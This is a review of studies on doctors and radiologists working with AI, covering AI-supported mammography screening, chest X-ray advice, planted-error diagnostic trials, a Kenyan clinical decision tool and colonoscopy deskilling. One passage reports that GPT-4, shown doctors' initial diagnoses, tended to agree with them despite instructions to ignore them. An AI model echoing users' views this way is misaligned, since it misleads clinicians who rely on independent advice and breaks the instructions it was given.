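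Accountability is a separate reason to keep a person involved. A customer may want someone who can explain a refusal and reverse it, and the law may require a person to decide. AI alone is then not an option, so the fair comparison is between people working with AI and people working alone, and people usually do better with AI. But reviewers kept for accountability don't necessarily make a firm's decisions more accurate.

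Reviewers can do better or worse in real work than in experiments. Taobao's supervisors had other customers to serve and earned no bonus for rescuing the AI's chats, while participants in an experiment at least have each case in front of them. Knowledge of the context should raise *c* and haste should lower it. A firm can measure both effects by keeping the AI's original answers and having an independent auditor check a random sample. The sample has to be large because errors are rare. If the AI is right 90% of the time, 1,000 cases contain only about 100 errors, and if the measured correction rate is 40%, the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 50%. The reviewer in the table spoils 45 right answers, so they would make the system worse at 30% and better at 50%.

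## Breast cancer screening with AI and radiologists

In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people saw the AI's answer and decided for themselves how to use it. The Swedish MASAI trial tested a more carefully planned arrangement on more than 100,000 women. An AI risk score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), and the radiologists saw the AI's marks only after looking at the scan themselves. The radiologists found more cancers with 44% fewer readings. In an experiment with chest X-rays, radiologists did no better on average with AI predictions than without them, although the AI was more accurate than most of them.

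### How MASAI divided the work

European screening programmes normally use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram and either clear the woman or recall her for further tests. They can refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together. The second reader catches some cancers that the first misses, but most of the scans they both read are of healthy women. In the control group of the MASAI trial, double reading found cancer in only 5 women per 1,000.

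Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe screening in which a commercial AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. The scale was designed so that about a tenth of scans would receive each score.

| AI risk score | Radiologists reading the scan | Suspicious areas marked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | No |
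| 8 or 9 | One | Yes |
| 10 | Two | Yes |

7.2% of scans scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to finish reading the scan before switching on the AI's marks. They were also supposed to recall women with roughly the top 1% of scores unless the AI's finding was obviously false. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, which suggests they felt free to disagree. The AI could not clear or recall anyone by itself, and if the software failed to analyse a scan, two radiologists read it as usual.

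Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported reading or to double reading without AI. The same sixteen radiologists read scans for both groups, so differences in their skill can't explain the results. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. However, they knew which group they were reading for, which could have affected how carefully they worked.

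### More cancers from fewer readings

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval) | 6.4 (5.7 to 7.1) | 5.0 (4.4 to 5.6) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False positives | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

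The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (confidence interval 9% to 51%). Radiologists recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, with only seven more false positives. Workload was measured in readings, not minutes, so the time saved may be smaller than the reduction in workload if it takes longer to look at a scan first without marks and then with them.

Finding more cancers can lead to overdiagnosis and unnecessary treatment, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Most of the additional cancers in MASAI were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and the AI group did not have more of the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts than the control group. However, 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, which tends to grow slowly. Screening with AI may have caught dangerous cancers early, but it probably also found some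 that could have been found later without harm.

### Cancers that appeared between screenings

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some are cancers the radiologists missed, and others are new and fast-growing.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.92) and 1.76 per 1,000 without it (1.42 to 2.15). The ratio is 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit, an 18% increase, narrowly met that test. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography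 more effective than standard screening* describes the result as a 12% reduction, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The improvement is statistically significant, but finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if it prevents no interval cancers. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 versus 93, by Telegraph India's counts). Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so without AI, most of the other 65 would probably have come to light at the next screening, or later, or never. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338/(338 + 93), or 78.4%.

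The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89) or larger than 2 cm (38 compared with 48). These differences are encouraging, but the researchers report them only descriptively. Two years of follow-up is too short to show whether screening with AI and radiologists prevents deaths.

### Did the radiologists learn from the AI?

The benefit of AI seems to have grown during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the interim detection rates for the first 80,033 women as 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Together with the final figures, these imply rates among the remaining women of roughly 7 per 1,000 with AI and 4.6 without. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the AI and came to trust it as they heard the test results of women they had recalled. The change could also be due to chance,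 because the later group was small.

MASAI did not test how well its radiologists read scans without AI afterwards, as researchers have done with doctors who perform colonoscopies.

### Radiologists who gained nothing from AI predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. They randomly varied whether a radiologist saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was an academic system from 2019 that used only the image and gave a probability for each condition. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the combined opinion of five experienced specialists as the right answer.

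The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they could see its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by about 18%, so they did take it into account. But their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history, however, reduced their errors by 4%, so people can contribute something that the AI lacks.

The average combines two opposite effects. AI predictions improved radiologists' answers when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and worsened them when the AI was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues also found that AI improved the answers of radiologists who were uncertain and worsened the answers of those who were confident that nothing was wrong. This second pattern is less convincing because regression to the mean could produce it. Regression to the mean could also explain the fall in ratings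 among Taobao's best workers.

### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

To find out what went wrong, the researchers estimated how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own reading. In simplified form, their model is

log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(odds from own reading)

The odds are the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that she doesn't. The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should change those odds. An ideal reasoner would have *b* = *d* = 1, and would count the AI's evidence only to the extent that it adds to their own reading.

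The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*. When a prediction, taken alone, should have raised the odds tenfold, it raised them only about 1.8-fold (10 to the power 0.26). Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting "automation neglect", the opposite of automation bias.

AI made some answers worse because radiologists treated its prediction as independent evidence, even though they and the AI had used the same X-ray. Their other mistake, giving the AI too little weight, can't explain this, because a radiologist who does so still moves in the right direction, just not far enough.

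Suppose 20% of patients have a certain disease. A radiologist sees a faint shadow, reads in the notes that it is probably an old scar, and puts the chance of disease at 10%. The AI, which has only the image, gives 40%. Because this is above the 20% average, she raises her estimate. But she had already taken the shadow into account, so the AI may have given her no new reason to suspect disease. If patients with both this shadow and the disease usually score well above 40%, she even has reason to lower her estimate.

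Radiologists varied a good deal, and 48% improved with AI. Agarwal and colleagues report that Daniel Martin's reanalysis, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically.

Experience may also reduce underuse of AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists using AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%. The drop could reflect well-founded trust or less careful checking.

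### Why the researchers would keep AI and people apart

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The answer depends on the prediction, the cost of a radiologist's time (about $10 per case) and the cost of missing a disease.

For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. Even if a miss is extremely expensive, radiologists should handle only about half the cases, and most of those without seeing the AI's prediction. Radiologists take time and add little when the AI is confident, and they do better without its advice when it is unsure. This approach goes further than Moehring's suggestion of sending the AI's uncertain cases to people, because it also hides the prediction from them.

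The policy was calculated from experimental data, and the study did not test it in a hospital. It covers one condition at a time, whereas a radiologist has to look for anything that might be wrong. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they received only the cases that were difficult for the AI. If they were trained to combine the AI's assessment with their own properly, many more cases should go to radiologists working with AI.

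### Routing cases and showing advice

An organisation that brings in AI to help read scans decides who reads which scan and, separately, what advice to show the reader and when. MASAI changed both at once, so its radiologists' better results with AI don't necessarily contradict the chest X-ray experiment.

Routing explains most of the saving in work, since over 90% of scans went to one radiologist instead of two. It is unlikely to explain the extra cancers detected, because removing a second reader should, if anything, reduce detection. The AI's scores and marks probably account for those, which means that experts can benefit from AI advice under the right conditions.

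Several differences could explain why advice helped in one study and not in the other. A mark on a mammogram gives the radiologist a spot to check, while she cannot see what a probability of 40% is based on. MASAI's radiologists looked at the scan before seeing any marks. They also worked with the system for up to 20 months and found out which of the women they recalled had cancer. No trial has tested these differences separately, and the two studies also used different software for different diseases.

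Some indirect evidence suggests that it matters whether radiologists see the AI's advice while they read the scans. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, in which AI mostly served as an extra check after a radiologist's reading. Detection rose by only 4% to 5% compared with double reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists in the Swedish study could not see the AI's results when they first read the scans.

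A wrong risk score can also make routing and advice fail together. In MASAI, radiologists saw the score partly so that they would be more alert to high-risk scans and less likely to recall women with low-risk ones. If the AI gives a low score to a scan with cancer, only one radiologist reads it, and the score has led that radiologist to expect no cancer. The interval cancer results suggest that this did not happen often enough to do serious harm overall.

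### Other screening results up to December 2026

A Spanish study published in March 2026 went further than MASAI by leaving low-risk scans to the AI alone. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that radiologists read only about a third of the scans. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. That is about seven more recalls for each additional cancer, compared with roughly one in MASAI. Leaving cases to AI alone can save work without lowering overall detection, though in Spain more healthy women had to come back for tests.

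MASAI's reduction in workload is typical of such arrangements, but its increase in cancer detection is not. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis covering more than a million examinations, found almost no average change in detection compared with double reading (ratio 1.01, confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07). In studies where AI sorted scans by risk, initial readings fell by 44% to 70% and recalls fell by 11% on average. Where AI acted as an independent reader, the effect on recalls ranged from a 20% fall to a 90% rise, depending partly on how the programme settled disagreements between AI and radiologists.

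*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports on the use of other software in Aberdeen, UK. Routine screening there found 106 cancers among 10,889 women, and AI helped to find 11 more that radiologists had missed. An IT error kept the scans of another 4,992 women from reaching the AI, which also could not read 1,260 scans because of its own exclusion rules.

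A risk threshold that works in one place may need changing in another. When researchers ran Google's system at 12 NHS sites, the threshold needed recalibrating because the live data differed from the earlier test data, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. A hospital that copied MASAI's cut-off without checking it locally could send too few scans to a second reader.

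Newer software may improve routing more than it reduces interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a commercial system on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but both gave it to about 45% of interval cancers.

AI can also select women for a different test. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial, which offered places to women who had AI risk scores in the top 6.9% even though radiologists had cleared their mammograms. The trial randomly assigned participants to an MRI scan or to no further imaging. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that "early detection failure" was less than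 a fifth as common with MRI as without it. Because all the participants had high AI scores, the trial shows the value of MRI for such women but not whether AI selects them better than another method would.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, as of September 2026, only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, had shown that AI increases cancer detection. A much larger British trial, now under way, is due to enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites and test whether software can replace the second radiologist (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

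## Doctors who are given wrong AI advice

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight, but doctors in other experiments have given AI too much weight and followed advice that was wrong. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* by planting mistakes in ChatGPT's advice to doctors in Pakistan. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

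### Errors in three of six cases

Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, other sources, or both. A random half had access to ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, while the other half had access to versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

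For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed next steps. Three other doctors scored the answers without knowing who had seen the errors.

| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
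| Score for the leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The second row adds less evidence than it seems. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, gives up to 18 points for the leading diagnosis and apparently about 12 for everything else. If the final scores used those weights, both rows mostly measure whether the doctor picked the right disease.

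The errors also did more damage in the cases where they occurred than the averages show. If all six cases were equally hard and the errors didn't affect the other three, the doctors scored about 62% on the three with wrong advice (2 × 73.3 − 84.9). That is 23 points below the group without planted errors, even though some doctors never looked at the advice.

### How one wrong detail affects a diagnosis

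The planted errors were meant to be subtle but serious, and a trained doctor should have been able to spot them. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) describes another trial in which ChatGPT made roughly this kind of mistake without anyone planting it. It wrote that a patient had a fever, although the case notes gave a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. One doctor pointed this out, and ChatGPT agreed.

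Another patient with that temperature might feel hot and tired, have a racing heart and have lost weight. An overactive thyroid would explain all of this, but the AI writes that the fever, racing heart and tiredness suggest an infection. A doctor who accepts the AI's claim of a fever will probably put infection first, counting the fever as evidence for it and against a thyroid problem. She then orders blood cultures but no thyroid test.

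Each of her steps follows sensibly from the one before. To catch the error, she would have to recheck a number she has already read, and the advice gives her no reason to. In the Pakistani trial, she would have had about 12 minutes for the whole case.

### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias, but wrong information from any source might have the same effect. A referral letter that wrongly mentioned a fever could have misled the same doctor. To show that doctors trust AI in particular too much, a trial would need another group that saw the same wrong text and believed a colleague had written it.

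The objection is a good one, but the errors are just as harmful to patients whatever caused them. The trial measured the doctors' answers but not how carefully they had checked the advice, so it can't show whether automation bias caused the errors. Some doctors may have checked the advice and found it convincing. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, because telling doctors to distrust AI won't help much if they are misled by plausible arguments.

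Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, provide some support for the objection. They had 46 doctors answer questions about skin disease, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them change their answers. When the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, doctors who thought that none of the sources supported the AI kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one did kept it in only 8 of 23. The doctors who switched seem to have been persuaded by apparent evidence more than they were deferring to a machine. But the doctors judged the sources themselves, and those already inclined to agree with the AI may have read them more generously.

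An older experiment with mammograms is harder to explain this way, because the supposed AI suggested a standard category for how suspicious each scan looked. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, the suggestions were right for the first 10 scans, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Suggestions from a respected colleague might have had the same effect, but the experiment didn't test that either.

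### The harm from errors and the value of the tool

Both groups in the Pakistan trial had ChatGPT, so the trial measures the harm from errors in its advice and can't show whether doctors would have been better off without it. The summary of a talk by Qazi (2026), *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, wrongly describes the 14-point drop as relative to "unassisted physicians".

The difference matters because the doctors with wrong advice were misled by the errors and also lacked the good advice that the other group was getting. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial by the same team with 60 AI-trained doctors, found an improvement that Qazi puts at 27.5 points. If good advice helped as much in the later trial, doctors with no AI would have scored about 57%, slightly less than the estimated 62% for doctors with wrong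 advice. This comparison is rough because the two trials had different participants and perhaps cases of different difficulty. Still, the 14-point gap is not evidence that ChatGPT made these doctors perform worse than they would have alone.

The net effect also depends on how often the advice is wrong. In the Pakistani trial, one group received wrong advice in half the cases, an error rate no hospital would knowingly accept. The AI that Chanda and colleagues tested was right about 87.5% of the time. It raised the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, though they would have done better by accepting every answer it gave. They switched to the AI's answer in 64.3% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right, and abandoned their own answer in 35.4% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong.

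These rates give a rough idea of how good an AI has to be. Let *a* be the share of questions it gets right, and suppose its mistakes are unrelated to the doctors' own. Then

change in accuracy = 0.292 × *a* × 0.643 − 0.708 × (1 − *a*) × 0.354

The first part of the formula is the doctors' errors that the AI corrects, and the second is the right answers that doctors abandon because of its advice. At *a* = 0.875 the formula gives a gain of 13 points, close to the 12 that Chanda and colleagues observed. At *a* = 0.5 it gives a loss of 3 points, and the gain and loss cancel out at about 57%. Doctors would probably become more sceptical of an AI that was wrong half the time if they could find out about its errors.

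### Coloured warnings beside the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) report their next trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They recruited 72 doctors trained in AI and used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. This time every doctor saw recommendations with errors in three of the six cases. A random half also saw two warnings. One gave ChatGPT's past accuracy on standard medical tests, and the other was a coloured signal for each case.

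The signal was based on how confident three language models, made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each rated themselves in the recommendation. According to the trial registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the signal was red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's past accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three ratings were 100%.

Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Everyone in the trial had the same mixture of good and bad advice, so this is better evidence for a remedy than the first trial could provide. Qazi and colleagues suggest the method could be used widely.

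However, the 7.6 points are an average over right and wrong advice, and a warning can also make doctors reject advice that is right. If the warnings made no difference when the advice was right, they added about 15 points when it was wrong. But the average would be about the same if they added 20 points when the advice was wrong and took away 5 when it was right. In that case, a hospital where one recommendation in ten was wrong would see a net loss of 2.5 points (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 5). Judging whether the warnings would help in practice therefore requires separate results for right and wrong advice.

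The signals may also have worked better in the trial than they would in a hospital. The researchers inserted the errors on purpose, so the three models had a fair chance of detecting them. When ChatGPT itself makes a mistake, other models may make the same one and approve it with high confidence. And since the doctors saw the colours together with a reminder that ChatGPT is fallible, the trial can't show whether the colours helped or whether the reminder alone would have been enough.

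Changing how the AI explains itself might be simpler. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a trial in which radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning step by step were better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Radiologists who saw a list of possible diagnoses were worse at rejecting wrong advice, perhaps because the list discouraged them from considering others.

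### Deciding before seeing the advice

Doctors who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advice on skin conditions with 153 primary care doctors and 623 members of the public. The doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department. But their accuracy held steady when the advice was wrong, while the public's fell by about 21%.

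In the winter of 2024–25, Everett and colleagues tested whether 70 American doctors did better when they saw an AI's opinion before or after giving their own. They used a version of GPT-4 that they had instructed to compare its own reasoning with the doctor's. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who gave their own opinion first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's and revising. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

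This is consistent with the dermatology result. The AI there averaged 87% by itself and the researchers planted no errors, so deferring to it usually helped. Deciding first protects doctors from bad advice, but they lose some of the benefit of good advice.

When doctors decided first, they pasted their answers into ChatGPT along with the case, and the AI tended to agree with them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. Everett and colleagues had told the AI to ignore the doctor's answers, but that did not always work. A hospital could avoid the problem by giving the AI only the case notes until it has produced its own list.

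Doctors who decide before seeing AI advice can still abandon a right answer, as many of Chanda and colleagues' participants did. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. They changed their answer in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting 29 errors and introducing 38. They introduced errors about as often under time pressure as without it, but their estimates seemed to end up further from the truth when they were rushed.

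### AI advice in working clinics

Real clinics differ from these experiments because doctors can examine the patient and the AI is usually right. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely tell notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. Wholesale copying therefore seems unlikely, but the test could easily miss a few doctors who had adopted a wrong diagnosis.

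A much larger trial took place between April and July 2025 at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 52 officers to use a tool based on GPT-4o and 51 to work without it (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The tool comments on what the officer has entered, so she has usually recorded her own view first. A green light means that no action is needed, yellow comes with advice, and red is a request to review the entry (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, 2025).

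Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Any benefit to patients over two weeks was probably small. But experts who reviewed 2,000 visits found that officers with the tool more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Patients, who never saw the tool, were equally satisfied in both groups, with a median rating of 4.

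The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed it fully in only 195 cases and ignored it in 232. The experts considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of those decisions concerned good advice, since only 82 of the alerts gave neutral or bad advice.

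These officers ignored good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice. A general warning that AI makes mistakes, such as the reminder of ChatGPT's past accuracy in Pakistan, could lead them to ignore even more good advice. Penda's clinics might gain more by finding out why officers ignore red alerts. The officers may be in a hurry, lack a drug or test that the AI recommends, or know something about the patient that they haven't typed in.

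## Whether staff keep their skills when they work with AI

Deskilling, unlike the mistake of following wrong AI advice, becomes visible only when doctors work without the AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, reported that after clinics in Poland started using AI, experienced doctors found fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without it than they had before. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of deskilling in medicine.

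### What the adenoma detection rate measures

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and looks for growths while slowly pulling it back. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients whose doctors have high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) gives 25% as the recommended minimum rate and 35% as the rate at which the risk of bowel cancer falls substantially.

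A single colonoscopy misses about a quarter of adenomas. Detection software is designed to reduce this by marking suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which the software raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

The adenoma detection rate also depends on patients' age. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger patients.

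### Detection before and after AI in Poland

Four Polish centres introduced the AI software in late 2021 as part of a trial in which the date determined whether it was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction. The nineteen doctors who performed them had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

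| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma or cancer | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The last column makes the result harder to interpret. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients (25.3%) than before they had it (28.4%). They may have become less attentive whether or not the AI was on, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The difference could also be chance.

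The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063 compared with 0.062), although these are so rare that the study could have missed a moderate change. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, warns that higher detection rates don't prove that AI prevents cancer, since many of the additional adenomas found with AI are tiny. For the same reason, a fall in the detection rate doesn't prove that more patients will develop cancer.

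### Did the doctors change, or the patients?

After AI was introduced, the patients examined without it were slightly younger than before, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and 45% were men, up from 38%. Adenomas are more common in older patients and in men. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds ratio for finding an adenoma changed only from 0.70 to 0.69, so these differences explain almost none of the fall in detection. But the adjustment grouped ages only as under 60 or not, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

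The missing reasons matter because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, during the second period. The centres used the freed capacity to examine diagnostic patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The real increase was larger, because the count excludes the first 100 examinations at each centre after it introduced AI.

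Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that a heavier workload could have tired the doctors or left them less time. However, the figures cover only diagnostic examinations, and because screening had stopped, the doctors may have been no busier overall. A change in the kind of patient seems at least as likely an explanation, because people who had waited months may have been less urgent cases.

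Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether the trial's random schedule assigned all the later examinations without AI. If doctors had some choice, they might have used the AI for patients they expected to have polyps. Even a perfect schedule would make patients examined with and without AI alike only within the same months, so February's patients could still differ from October's.

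The fall also varied widely between centres. From the published counts, detection without AI dropped from 39.7% to 27.6% at one centre and from 21.7% to 20.9% at another. Without the centre where it fell most, the rate went from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The overall result clearly depends heavily on that centre, although it would be unfair to exclude it for that reason. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean as a possible reason why the centres with the highest rates fell furthest, but it would not normally lower the average of all four.

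Three of the Polish researchers called the study hypothesis-generating in a published reply to letters about it. That seems right, because the fall in detection is probably real but the study cannot show that AI caused it.

### Colonoscopy studies that found no loss

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

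| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance had clearly changed by the end. However, the estimate for the experienced doctors is imprecise and compatible with a fall of about 5 points. The AI had not helped these doctors even while it was on. They may have paid it little attention and so had little chance to become dependent on it.

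The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the time of the last measurement, while the Polish doctors kept alternating between days with it and days without it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and their detection without AI did not decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, called this a reassuring signal. The researchers' *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) adds that the doctors with high detection rates kept their improved performance in later examinations without AI. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could have hidden a small harmful effect of AI.

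Orzeszko and colleagues compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it, using each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations after training. The AI-trained doctors had a higher detection rate (35.5% against 30.3%) and spent about a minute longer looking, perhaps because they had learned from frequent alerts to inspect the bowel slowly. The reported confidence interval for the difference in detection rates (2.9 to 7.6 points) is based on the 6,000 patients, but the study compared only three doctors with three others, so one unusually good doctor could account for much of the difference.

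### Fraction problems after the chatbot is gone

The randomised experiments on how people perform without AI after using it cover much less time than a career. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three of them, with 1,222 people recruited online. In two, participants worked on fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some could ask GPT-5, which already had the solution to each problem, so they could get it just by typing "answer?". They then lost access to the AI without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. The other experiment used reading comprehension questions.

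These are the results on the final three questions. The effect size (Cohen's *d*) is for the share solved and, like Hedges' *g*, is in standard deviations.

| | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Effect size | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fractions experiment | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Second fractions experiment | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
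| Reading | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying its answers, so more of them stayed in the AI group. The second experiment used a test without AI to decide whom to exclude, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in how often they skipped problems was small enough to be due to chance.

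Skipping is a sign of reduced effort, because participants lost nothing by guessing. If they would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain about half of the gap in each experiment. The rest could come from missed practice or careless answers. However, their pay did not depend on correct answers, and people with a customer or patient in front of them have more reason to keep trying.

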